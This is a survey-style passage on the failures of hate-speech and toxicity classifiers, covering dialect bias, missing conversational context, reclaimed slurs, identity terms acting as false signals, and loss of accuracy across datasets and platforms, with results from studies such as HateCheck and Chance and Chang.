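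Audits of LLMs for dialect bias have mostly examined tasks other than hate-speech labeling. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes an audit in which Hofmann and colleagues gave tweets in AAE and in standard American English to models up to GPT-4 and asked the models about the writers. The models associated the AAE writers with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminality. In their own audit, Harvey and colleagues found that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, gave worse answers to questions in AAE and several other dialects. Both results give reason to suspect that an LLM would also label AAE posts differently, but neither audit tested hate-speech labeling.

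Harvey and colleagues also criticise the paired tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used. Crowd workers had produced the standard English versions by rewriting AAE tweets. They had instructions to correct punctuation, remove emoticons, spell out abbreviations and replace the n-word, so the pairs differed in formality as well as dialect. They were also supposed to keep other swear words, but in more than 10% of pairs the AAE tweet contained more of these than the standard English version. Some rewrites changed the tone completely, for example by turning an angry tweet into a polite request.

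This flaw would be especially serious in a test of hate-speech classifiers, because an auditor using the paired tweets could mistake the effect of swear words for an effect of dialect. When Harris and colleagues replaced the swear words and kept the AAE, the share of tweets labelled offensive fell from 96% to 64%.

Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing AAE tweets with ordinary tweets in other dialects, which are likely to be similarly informal, or collecting new text from speakers of each dialect. If neither is practical, an auditor can use Multi-VALUE, a program that applies documented grammatical rules to turn standard English into other dialects. Because it changes the grammar but not the profanity, it could provide the comparison missing from the study by Harris and colleagues.

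To estimate false positive rates on real posts, an auditor would also need AAE speakers to judge which of the AAE posts are harmless. The auditor would need about 1,140 harmless posts in each dialect, a manageable number, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 2% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level.

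## Context: the speaker, the conversation and the use of a word

The same sentence containing a reclaimed slur can be friendly from one person and hateful from another. Context here means information outside the words of a post that changes the post's correct label. Better training on text alone could in principle stop a classifier from penalizing African American English grammar, but it can't supply context that the classifier never receives.

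Whether a post is hate speech depends mainly on three kinds of context: who is speaking and to whom, what the post replies to, and whether the author uses a hateful phrase or only quotes it. Local knowledge also matters, as when a neighbourhood's name stands for the people who live there. In each invented pair below, the same words have different labels. As before, "Go count your herring" is an old taunt against Norlanders.

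| Post | Harmless | Hateful | What differs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Counted your herring yet?" | A Norlander teases her brother | A stranger comments on a Norlander family's wedding photo | Speaker and addressee |
| "Send them all back" | Reply to "The shop delivered forty broken chairs" | Reply to "Forty Norlander families moved in this week" | The conversation |
| "Norlanders smell of fish" | A museum captions a photo of a shop sign from 1920 | A user gives an opinion | Quotation or use |

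A classifier that receives only the text must give two posts with the same wording the same score, so if one is hateful and the other is not, it gets one of them wrong. If a share *q* of the posts with a certain wording are hateful, the classifier can label at most the larger of *q* and 1 − *q* of them correctly. When *q* is 10%, it is most accurate if it labels none of them hateful, but it then misses every hateful post.

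A position paper, *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), argues that context is part of what toxicity is, not just an extra input that improves predictions. It defines toxicity as a violation of norms that causes stress to a particular audience in a particular context. On this view, the text "Send them all back" is neither toxic nor non-toxic apart from the context in which it appears. Annotators who see only the text are therefore labelling something other than toxicity, and even a classifier that agreed with them perfectly would not be measuring toxicity.

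### HateCheck

Many posts can be labelled hateful or harmless from their text alone. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests classifiers only on such posts. The researchers interviewed 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that work on online hate, reviewed earlier research, and chose 29 abilities to test. Eighteen of the tests use hateful cases, and the other eleven use harmless cases that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" in contrast to "I hate immigrants". Five trained annotators checked each case, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.93, and the researchers dropped the doubtful cases, leaving 3,728.

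HateCheck deliberately leaves out cases that depend on the speaker or the conversation, so it is an easier test than the pairs above. Its cases include "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you", and a reader can tell that the first expresses solidarity and the second is an insult without knowing who wrote either.

The researchers fine-tuned two BERT models on the Davidson and Founta datasets and tested them alongside two commercial tools, Perspective API and SiftNinja, as they stood in December 2020 and January 2021. The table gives the share of cases each one labelled correctly.

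| Test | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slur as an attack | Hate | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | Not hate | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Harmless profanity | Not hate | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | Not hate | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Not hate | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
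| Neutral mention of a group | Not hate | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100% |

SiftNinja caught only 9% of the hateful cases, so its high scores in the lower rows come mostly from flagging very little. The other three models wrongly flagged most of the posts that quoted hate in order to condemn it, even though the posts themselves contained the quotation marks and condemnation needed to classify them correctly.

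Accuracy on reclaimed slurs ranged from 18.5% to 39.5% and depended mostly on which slur the post contained. The Davidson model was right on 17 of the 19 cases with the n-word and all 15 with "bitch", but wrong on all 47 with the other three slurs. Annotators of the Davidson dataset had mostly labelled tweets containing the n-word or "bitch" as "offensive", and the researchers merged that label into "not hate", so the model's correct answers probably have little to do with recognising friendly use. SiftNinja scored 18.5% by getting all the "bitch" cases right and every other case wrong.

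The models classified harmless profanity almost perfectly, which shows they could learn that a word has more than one use. Training data contains many posts that swear about everyday annoyances but far fewer friendly uses of slurs, which annotators often mislabel.

A system can score high on HateCheck overall and still fail on reclaimed slurs, because they make up only 81 of the 3,728 cases. A system that got all 81 wrong and everything else right would have a macro-F1 of 0.974, almost the same as GPT-6 Sol's 0.976, though Sol's errors may be in other cases. There is even less evidence for other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, omits reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent of the English cases.

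### Identity words as false signals

A classifier can learn to treat words that name a group as signs of hate, even when they are not slurs. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) examined this problem in a toxicity classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

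The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, then

share of comments with "gay" that are toxic = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 58%

A comment with the word "gay" was therefore about six times as likely to be toxic as an average comment. By the same calculation, 38% of comments with "homosexual" and 11% of comments with "black" were toxic. Among comments like these, a classifier that raises the score whenever it finds "gay" will be right more often than not, but it will be wrong about people who use the word to describe themselves. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of classifiers that rate "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic.

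Dixon's team tried to fix the imbalance by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words and were almost certainly harmless. They measured the result on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting 51 identity words into templates such as "I hate all …" and "… people are just like everyone else". Their measure of bias adds up how far each word's false positive rate lies from the overall one:

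bias = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, summed over the words *t*

The total fell 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages instead raised it slightly, from 74.13 to 77.72, so the improvement came from the team's choice of passages. The classifier performed about as well as before on ordinary comments. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, went from 0.960 to 0.959.

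The method works for words whose harmless uses are easy to find in bulk. An encyclopaedia has plenty of neutral sentences with "gay" but hardly any in which friends greet each other with a slur. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) studied what linguists of queer communities call "mock impoliteness", in which people trade insults playfully, partly to get used to coping with hostility. The researchers ran tweets by well-known American drag queens through a popular toxicity-scoring service, and many of the drag queens got higher toxicity scores than white nationalists.

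The result has two possible causes, and the comparison can't separate them. The service may have scored friendly insults as hostile. It was also scoring rudeness rather than hate speech, and a white nationalist can argue politely that other races are inferior. A platform that used such scores to find hate speech would make mistakes for both reasons, but only the first is a failure to account for context.

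### Reclaimed slurs in newer systems

Platforms are replacing tools such as Perspective API with LLMs that apply a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether these LLMs handle reclaimed slurs any better. They used 300 posts, of which 100 contain the n-word, 100 a homophobic slur and 100 "bitch". At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. A use counted as reclaimed if it expressed pride or was part of a conversation within the group, and otherwise as derogatory.

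The study tested four general-purpose LLMs (GPT-4o and three small open models), four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and Perspective API. Agreement with the community's majority label was close to chance, with kappas from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for "bitch" and lowest for the n-word, on which nearly every system agreed with the annotators less often than chance. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts, the share that were reclaimed uses. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only with extra instructions.

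As a group, general-purpose models did no better or worse than the moderation systems. WildGuard did worst, because it flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

The extra instructions defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the group. They improved F1 for four systems and lowered it for two, Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' explanations changed more consistently than their decisions, repeating words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", whichever label they chose. The auditors also added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed. The average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, and F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to lower scores for both kinds of post. But the drop was about twice as large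 for reclaimed posts, so the sentence may have helped the model a little in distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory use.

The comparison without extra instructions is somewhat unfair to the models. Annotators answered a question that began "Suppose the author is in-group", while the basic prompt said nothing about the author. A model that treated the author as an outsider could reasonably choose the other label. The scores that stayed low even when the prompt said to suppose the author was in-group are stronger evidence of a real weakness.

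Several other features limit what the audit can show about moderation today. GPT-4o is from 2024, and the open models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nearly half of the posts come from Dynahate, a dataset of posts that people wrote to be hard for classifiers. WildGuard and LlamaGuard were built to check chatbot conversations. The auditors had to treat their "unsafe" verdicts as "derogatory", although either system could label a post unsafe for another reason.

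In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five openly available systems in eleven languages, using HateCheck and its multilingual version. They argue that systems both flag harmless posts and miss hateful ones because they judge a message by its words instead of by what it does. All three have an interest in this conclusion through Tuteliq, which sells software for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations. Sabadin founded and runs the company, Harding is its chief scientist, and Kingston advises it. They tested no Tuteliq product, and anyone can check their results because the test cases and code are public.

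Their test compares harmless cases that look hateful, such as quoted or negated hate, with hateful cases that contain no slur or swear word. A system that reacts only to slurs and swear words will tend to rank the harmless cases as more hateful. The table shows results for two LLM-based moderation models, Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard (7 billion). The last column gives the balanced accuracy of individual native-speaking annotators, which the researchers treat as comparable to an AUC.

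| Language | Harmless cases flagged: Qwen3Guard / PolyGuard | Hateful cases missed: Qwen3Guard / PolyGuard | AUC: Qwen3Guard / PolyGuard | Annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 26% / 61% | 9% / 1% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 31% / 64% | 9% / 4% | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 30% / 63% | 12% / 5% | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 29% / 69% | 63% / 16% | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.86 |
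| Hindi in Latin script | 20% / 57% | 77% / 40% | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.92 |

The annotators clearly outperformed the systems in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators had called 55% of the harmless cases hateful. A smaller version of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged an AUC of 0.65 in the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi. The two larger models averaged 0.81 in those nine languages, but were barely better than the smaller version in Arabic and no better in Hindi. The smaller version flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs in the English test.

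A low false positive rate can misleadingly suggest fair treatment when it is considered by itself. Both models flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed the most hate there.

These results support the claim that current moderation models rely too much on wording. The study didn't test a system designed to recognise behaviour, so it doesn't show that one would do better. It also used the moderation models outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot.

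### How often the conversation changes the label

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) measured how often the surrounding conversation changes whether a comment is judged toxic. Two separate groups of crowd workers labelled 250 random comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the parent comment (the one being replied to). With this context, the label changed for 13 comments (5.2%), nine from harmless to toxic and four from toxic to harmless.

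That seems rare, but few of the comments were toxic to begin with. Workers without context found 11 toxic comments and workers with context found 16, and only 7 comments were on both lists. The two groups therefore disagreed on 13 of the 20 comments that either group considered toxic. Some of this disagreement would have occurred even with the same context, because different people did the labelling and only three of them judged each comment. A second group without context would have shown how much, but the study didn't include one.

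The team then tested whether context helps classifiers. They trained BERT and an older kind of neural network on up to 10,000 comments, with and without the parent comment. Including the parent comment did not consistently improve performance. BERT's AUC was between 0.73 and 0.76 in every version. Perspective API's AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.82 when it received the parent comment and the reply as one text, but the difference was not statistically significant.

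Pérez, Luque and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, found that context helped. They collected replies to tweets by Argentine news outlets about the pandemic. Two native speakers labelled each reply after seeing the outlet's tweet and the article, and a third labelled the replies that either of them had called hateful. A Spanish version of BERT reached an F1 of 65.5 from the reply alone and 69.7 with the outlet's tweet added. Recall rose from 60% to 65%, precision from 72% to 75%, and macro-F1 from 79.8 to 82.2. Adding the whole article raised F1 less than adding only the tweet, to 68.1.

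The two studies differ in almost every respect that affects how much context can help.

| | Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Pérez and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | Toxicity | Hate speech |
| Posts | Random Wikipedia comments | Replies to news stories that had attracted slurs |
| Share with the label | 1.5% (labelled in context) | 15.3% |
| Context given to the classifier | The parent comment | The news outlet's tweet, with or without the article |
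| Positive posts in each test | About 30 | About 1,700 |

How much context improves a classifier's overall accuracy depends mostly on the share of posts whose correct label changes with context. If context raises accuracy on those posts by 20 percentage points and changes nothing for the rest, overall accuracy rises by one point when they make up 5% of all posts and by six points when they make up 30%. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), a follow-up by members of the Pavlopoulos team, explains the earlier result in the same way. Existing toxicity classifiers made larger errors on posts whose labels depended more on context, but such posts were too rare in ordinary datasets to affect the overall score.

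The Wikipedia experiment was also too small to rule out a useful gain. Each test had about 30 toxic comments, so an improvement of two or three points would be indistinguishable from random variation.

A news headline often names a group that replies attack without naming. Annotators of the Argentine data labelled one reply, little more than an order to get to work, as hatred of a social class because it appeared under a story about protesters demanding a minimum wage. Context raised F1 most for hatred of criminals (by 17 points) and of LGBTI people (by 12). It helped least with attacks on appearance and on political groups, perhaps because these more often name their target.

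Part of the gain may come from the classifier having learned that stories about transgender people attract hate, which can lead it to raise the score of every reply to such a story, regardless of the reply's content. Pérez and colleagues note that words like "transgender" in a headline give the classifier a hint, yet it still missed many attacks on transgender people, such as referring to a woman as a man. The rise in precision suggests that it didn't flag everything under those headlines.

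*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) concludes from earlier studies that people judge toxicity differently when they see the surrounding conversation. Models given the same context in those studies had not improved and sometimes got worse.

### Showing an LLM the parent comment

An LLM might use a conversation better than BERT because it has learned from far more dialogue. Yue and Vance (2026) tested this in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, using Claude Haiku 5.5 as their main LLM and 1.25 million comments from news sites. Crowd workers had labelled the comments for toxicity without seeing the parent comment.

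Haiku treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. It labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single crowd worker, judged against the others, flagged 6% and 10% of these two groups.

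This error makes toxicity falsely appear to rise deeper in a thread, where people say "you" more often because they are answering each other. With each level of replies, the share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowd's labels but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Replacing "you" with "they" throughout a sample of the comments removed two thirds of the distortion, so the pronoun itself caused much of it.

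Among replies, the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's grew from 1.29 points per level without the parent comment to 1.59 with it, even though the parent should have helped by showing that the author is simply answering someone. For the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the gap stayed about the same (1.41 without the parent and 1.42 with it). With the parent shown, changing the pronouns in both comments removed only 25% of Haiku's distortion among replies where either comment addressed someone. Something else in the exchange, perhaps the disagreement, was apparently affecting Haiku's results.

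In a separate set of about 9,900 replies, people who saw the parent comment called 1.2% toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original crowd workers. Context seems to have made these people more lenient and the Wikipedia annotators stricter, but different people labelled the comments each time, so neither change can be attributed to context alone.

The study measured toxicity, and an LLM that is asked about hate speech should be less likely to react to "you". But Haiku also over-flagged the word on Gab, where Yue and Vance asked about hate speech. A platform that adds the parent comment to its prompts therefore needs to test whether the labels improve, using replies whose correct label depends on the parent, because the difference would barely show in an average over all posts.

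### Inferring who is speaking

The parent comment is usually public. The speaker's identity often isn't, and users have good reasons to object to a platform that tries to work it out. The case for doing so, and the objections, can be set out in steps:

1. The correct label for some posts depends on whether the author belongs to the group that a word refers to.
2. A classifier can label those posts correctly only if it knows whether the author belongs.
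3. Most users don't state their race or sexuality, so the platform would have to infer it from their names, photographs, contacts or language.
4. That inference invades privacy, and a leak or a mistaken guess could put a gay user in danger in some countries.
5. If a platform makes exceptions for members of a group, hostile users can pretend to be members.

The first step is well supported. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators who knew an author's likely race found fewer AAE tweets offensive. The second step is too strong. HateCheck's annotators almost always agreed on its reclaimed slurs without knowing who had written them, although its authors chose clear cases. Group membership doesn't settle the label either. Chance and Chang point out that members of a group sometimes use a slur to demean one another, and that an outsider may quote it harmlessly.

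The importance of the fifth step depends on how many people would cheat. Suppose 1,000 posts contain a slur. Members of the group it targets wrote 900 of them in a friendly way, and outsiders wrote the other 100 as attacks. A platform estimates each author's identity, is right 90% of the time, and exempts the authors it identifies as members.

| Rule | Attacks flagged | Friendly posts flagged | Precision |
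| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag every post with the slur | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 10% |
| Exempt apparent members | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| The same, after 60 attackers pose as members | 36 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 29% |

With widespread cheating, the exemption still spares most of the friendly posts, but now almost two thirds of the attacks get through. A real estimate would probably be less accurate than 90%. If it relied on dialect, for example, African Americans who don't write in AAE would lose the exemption.

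The privacy objection also applies to conversations. Sabadin and colleagues, who favour judging messages by what they do, concede that this requires more context and so exposes more of people's ordinary private speech to analysis. The objection is weakest for public replies, which anyone can already see, and strongest for private messages and for guesses about race or sexuality.

A platform can avoid most of these guesses by not removing posts automatically just because they contain a reclaimed word. Chance and Chang recommend that automated systems decide only cases that don't depend on the speaker's identity, and that people review the rest. Reviewers would need to see the thread, because with only the post they would lack the same information as the classifier. Users who appeal could also explain their relationship to the word, choosing what to disclose. Some would lie, but lying in each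 appeal takes more effort than changing a profile once, and a reviewer could compare the explanation with the conversation.

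## Why classifiers lose accuracy on other datasets, platforms and periods

A classifier transfers well if it stays accurate when it is trained on labelled posts from one setting (the source) and used in another (the target). The two settings can be different datasets, platforms, languages, periods or cities. Missing context limits a text-only classifier in any setting, but a change of setting adds further errors, which can be severe. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, tested two classifiers with published F1 scores above 90%. On a different collection of tweets, each missed about seven in eight of the hateful ones.

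### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is any difference between source and target in the posts, in how common hate is, or in what counts as hate. If *x* is a post and *y* its label, the joint probability p(x, y) describes a setting completely, and it can be split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how common each kind of post is, p(y) is the share of posts that are hateful, p(y | x) is the probability that a given post counts as hateful, and p(x | y) is how common each kind of post is among hateful posts and among non-hateful posts.

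| Kind of shift | What changes | Example | Can it be repaired without new labels? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | p(x). The posts differ, but any given post would keep its label. | People on one forum taunt Norlanders with the word "herring". On another they use a fish emoji. | Sometimes |
| Prevalence shift | p(y). Hate is more or less common, but hateful posts look the same as before, and so do harmless ones. | A forum bans most of the people who post hate, and the hateful share of its posts falls from 3% to 0.5%. | Yes |
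| Concept shift | p(y \| x). The same post gets a different label. | "Greens are vermin" breaks one platform's rules but not another's. | No |

Prevalence shift is the easiest shift to correct. If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities in the source, the corrected odds are the original odds multiplied by the ratio of the target's prevalence odds to the source's. A post that scores 0.9 in a balanced dataset has odds of 9 to 1. On a feed where 0.7% of posts are hateful, its corrected odds are 9 × 1/142, a probability of about 6%. The correction requires the target's prevalence, which a researcher can estimate from unlabelled posts as long as p(x | y) is the same in both datasets. It makes the scores accurate probabilities for the target but doesn't improve the ranking of posts, so precision will still be lower where hate is rare.

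A developer can reduce covariate shift by weighting each source post in training by p(x) in the target divided by p(x) in the source. Estimating these weights requires only unlabelled posts. If football makes up 20% of the source posts and 2% of the target posts, each football post counts a tenth as much. But weighting can't help with the fish emoji if it never appears in the source.

Unlabelled posts can't be used to detect concept shift, a change in the rule for what counts as hate speech, because they look the same under the old rule and the new one. Someone has to label posts again, or at least write down the new rule for a language model to use. Writing it down may not help, because when Paschalides and colleagues gave language models a dataset's own definition, agreement fell as often as it rose.

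(Strictly, prevalence shift changes p(y | x) too, as the post whose probability fell from 90% to 6% shows. Concept shift here means only a change in the rule or in people's judgement.)

Real settings usually differ in all three ways at once, and researchers can create concept shift just by combining datasets. Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023), in *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, point out that some datasets label only misogyny. In such a dataset, a racist tweet about men belongs in the negative class. When researchers rename that class "not hateful", the tweet's label contradicts the one it would get in a general hate-speech dataset.

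### A limit on the error in the target

Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved an upper limit on how badly a classifier *h* can do in a target setting. Leaving out the allowance for finite samples, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d + λ

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the shares of posts that *h* labels wrongly in the target and in the source.
- *d* measures how different the posts are. Take any two classifiers of the same type as *h* and find how often they disagree with each other in the source and in the target. The largest gap between those two rates, over all possible pairs, is *d*.
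- λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier of that type can reach.

For example, suppose two word-count models differ only in how they treat the fish emoji. They agree on every source post, so we can't tell from the source labels which is right. If they disagree on 4% of target posts, *d* is at least 4%.

Concept shift raises λ. If 5% of the posts in each setting would get the opposite label in the other, any classifier must be wrong about each of those posts in one of the settings, so λ is at least 5%. With a source error of 4%, a *d* of 6% and a λ of 5%, the target error could be as high as 15%.

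Unlabelled posts are enough to estimate *d*, but estimating λ requires labels from the target. A developer without those labels can therefore make the two sets of posts look alike and still have no guarantee of accuracy on the target. The bound also limits only the overall error rate, so when hate is rare, a classifier could miss all of it and still stay within a very low limit.

### Topics, search terms and authors

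Much of the loss in accuracy comes from how researchers collected the training posts. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six datasets, reducing the labels in each to abusive or not abusive. The clearest problems were in the tweets that Waseem and Hovy had collected by keyword and labelled for sexism and racism. Many of those tweets were about whether women should be football commentators.

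The researchers ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which for abusive tweets amounts to

PMI = log (share of tweets with the word that are abusive / share of all tweets that are abusive)

In this dataset, 35.3% of tweets were abusive, so any word that appeared only in abusive tweets would score log(1 / 0.353), or 1.04, regardless of its meaning. The four highest-scoring words were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In the Founta dataset, which is closer to a random sample, the highest-scoring words were swear words, insults and slurs.

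A classifier trained on such data can treat mentions of football as a sign of sexism. Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText, a simple text classifier, on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive, so no more than about 7% of the flagged tweets were abusive. Deleting 25 topic words from the original dataset lowered the classifier's F1 on that dataset from 80.5 to 74.7. Deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3, so the search terms themselves had become clues to the label.

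Other collections had their own false signals. In one, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the best predictors of abuse, because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In a collection of Facebook posts, common Arabic first names predicted abuse.

A classifier could also do well on the Waseem and Hovy data by recognising how a few prolific users write and what they write about. One account had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. Arango and colleagues calculated that a program that only identified the two most prolific hateful users would reach an F1 of 87%.

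They then re-examined two published results on this dataset, both from neural networks older than BERT. One method had learned its word representations from all the labelled tweets, including those in the test set. The other had copied each hateful tweet several times before splitting the data into training and test sets. With three copies of each hateful tweet and a random tenth of the data set aside for testing, a hateful test tweet has a 99% chance (1 − 0.1²) of also having a copy in the training data. The table gives each method's macro-F1 before and after corrections.

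| Test | Method that used test tweets | Method that copied tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| After correcting the mistake | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| On authors absent from the training data | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| On HatEval, a set of tweets about women and immigrants | 47.5 | 47.2 |

(The first two rows average over three classes and the others over two, so only large differences matter.) Part of the apparent fall in accuracy arose because the published scores were too high. But both methods also failed on new authors within the same dataset, where the platform and the labelling rule were unchanged.

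Arango and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by keeping at most 250 tweets per author in each class and adding hateful tweets from the Davidson dataset. The new training set was half the size, yet F1 for hateful tweets on HatEval rose from about 21 to 53 for one method and 62 for the other. These scores overstate the improvement, because 42% of the HatEval tweets are hateful and flagging every tweet would score 59. The hateful share of the training data had also risen, from 32% to 42%, which probably made both methods flag more tweets. Macro-F1, which penalises indiscriminate flagging, rose by only four and seven points.

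### Tests on other datasets

In *HierSentNet*, Alve, Naznin and colleagues (2024) trained logistic regression on short sequences of words and characters, using two datasets with the same three labels (hate, offensive and neither). The table gives macro-F1.

| Trained on | Tested on Davidson | Tested on HateXplain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | 74.5 | 45.1 |
| HateXplain | 50.7 | 66.2 |

Changing the training data lowered this model's score by 21 points on HateXplain and 24 on Davidson. Across all the versions tested, some of which made the decision in two stages, the drop ranged from 21 to 31 points.

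The errors point to concept shift. Of the 143 hateful tweets in the Davidson test set, the model trained on HateXplain labelled about 28 as hate and 83 as offensive. It therefore recognised 78% of them as abusive, but usually classed them as offensive rather than hateful. It also labelled 66 offensive tweets as hate. Under prevalence shift, the model should have labelled too many tweets as hate, because hate is far more common in HateXplain than in the Davidson data. Instead, it labelled only about 112 as hate, fewer than the 143 that were hateful.

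Results from Bourgeade and colleagues support the view that much of the loss arises because datasets separate hate from offence in different places. They removed the offensive tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets, leaving only hateful and ordinary ones, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on each. The Founta-trained model scored 82.5 on Davidson, compared with 93.3 for the Davidson-trained one. The Davidson-trained model scored 74.5 on Founta, compared with 80.8 for the Founta-trained one. These losses of 11 and 6 points are well below those in *HierSentNet*, but RoBERTa is also a stronger model than logistic regression, which may explain some of the difference.

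Fortuna and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Bourgeade and colleagues, found that classifiers of toxicity, abuse or offensiveness transfer more easily than classifiers of hate speech. Those categories depend more on particular words, such as swear words, which mean much the same thing in most datasets. Transfer also depended on the choice of model and its accuracy on its own dataset.

Pretrained language models still lose accuracy on datasets other than the one used to fine-tune them. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, fine-tuned four language models on each of twelve English Twitter datasets and tested every model on all twelve. BERTweet, which was pretrained on tweets, reached a macro-F1 of 87 on the sexism dataset used to fine-tune it but only 52 on another dataset whose hateful tweets were mostly sexist. Training on a mixture of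 datasets helped even without more data. BERTweet averaged 68.6 when fine-tuned on about 5,290 tweets drawn from all the datasets, compared with 58.3 when fine-tuned on the same number from the best single dataset.

*Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck, 2019) found that adding more non-abusive posts to training data may harm transfer, even though it makes the data more like a real feed. A likely reason is that a model trained mostly on harmless posts is less likely to flag anything unfamiliar. Correcting the scores after training to reflect how common abuse is in the feed avoids this problem.

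Training and test data can differ even within one dataset. RoBERTa scored 38.2 on HatEval's test tweets about immigrants after training on HatEval's training tweets, but 63.7 after training on the Davidson and Founta datasets combined. Bourgeade and colleagues attribute this to a large difference between HatEval's training and test portions.

### Tests on other platforms

Arango and colleagues cite early cross-platform experiments in which classifiers trained on tweets reached an F1 below 10% on comments from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Formspring, and 15% on YouTube comments. The tweets in the first of these experiments came from the Waseem and Hovy dataset, so the change of platform may not explain the low scores. Wiegand and colleagues' results, reported as macro-F1 for FastText, allow a fairer comparison because they include two Twitter datasets and one from Wikipedia.

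| Trained on | Tested on Wikipedia comments | Tested on Founta tweets | Tested on Waseem and Hovy tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia comments | 88.2 | 85.8 | 60.3 |
| Founta tweets | 84.7 | 87.3 | 64.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy tweets | 61.2 | 60.9 | 80.5 |

Classifiers trained on Wikipedia and tested on the Founta tweets, or the reverse, lost less than four points. Those trained on one of the two Twitter datasets and tested on the other lost 16 points in one direction and 26 in the other. How researchers chose the posts therefore mattered much more than which platform the posts came from.

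This may hold only for open abuse. About three quarters of the abusive posts in both the Wikipedia and the Founta data contained a word from a list of abusive terms, compared with 44% in the Waseem and Hovy data. People swear in much the same way on Wikipedia and Twitter, but coded hate probably varies more between platforms, and the Wikipedia and Founta data contain less of it.

Platforms can also differ in how hard their abuse is to detect, even for a classifier trained on the same platform. To separate the effect of the sampling method from that of the source, Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, drew random samples and samples on contentious topics, such as immigration and feminism, from each of two large collections. They trained a word-based classifier on each sample. The table gives F1 for abusive posts, with training and test posts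 always from the same sample.

| Collection | Random sample | Topic sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia discussion pages | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments, a platform for public comments | 33.7 | 28.9 |

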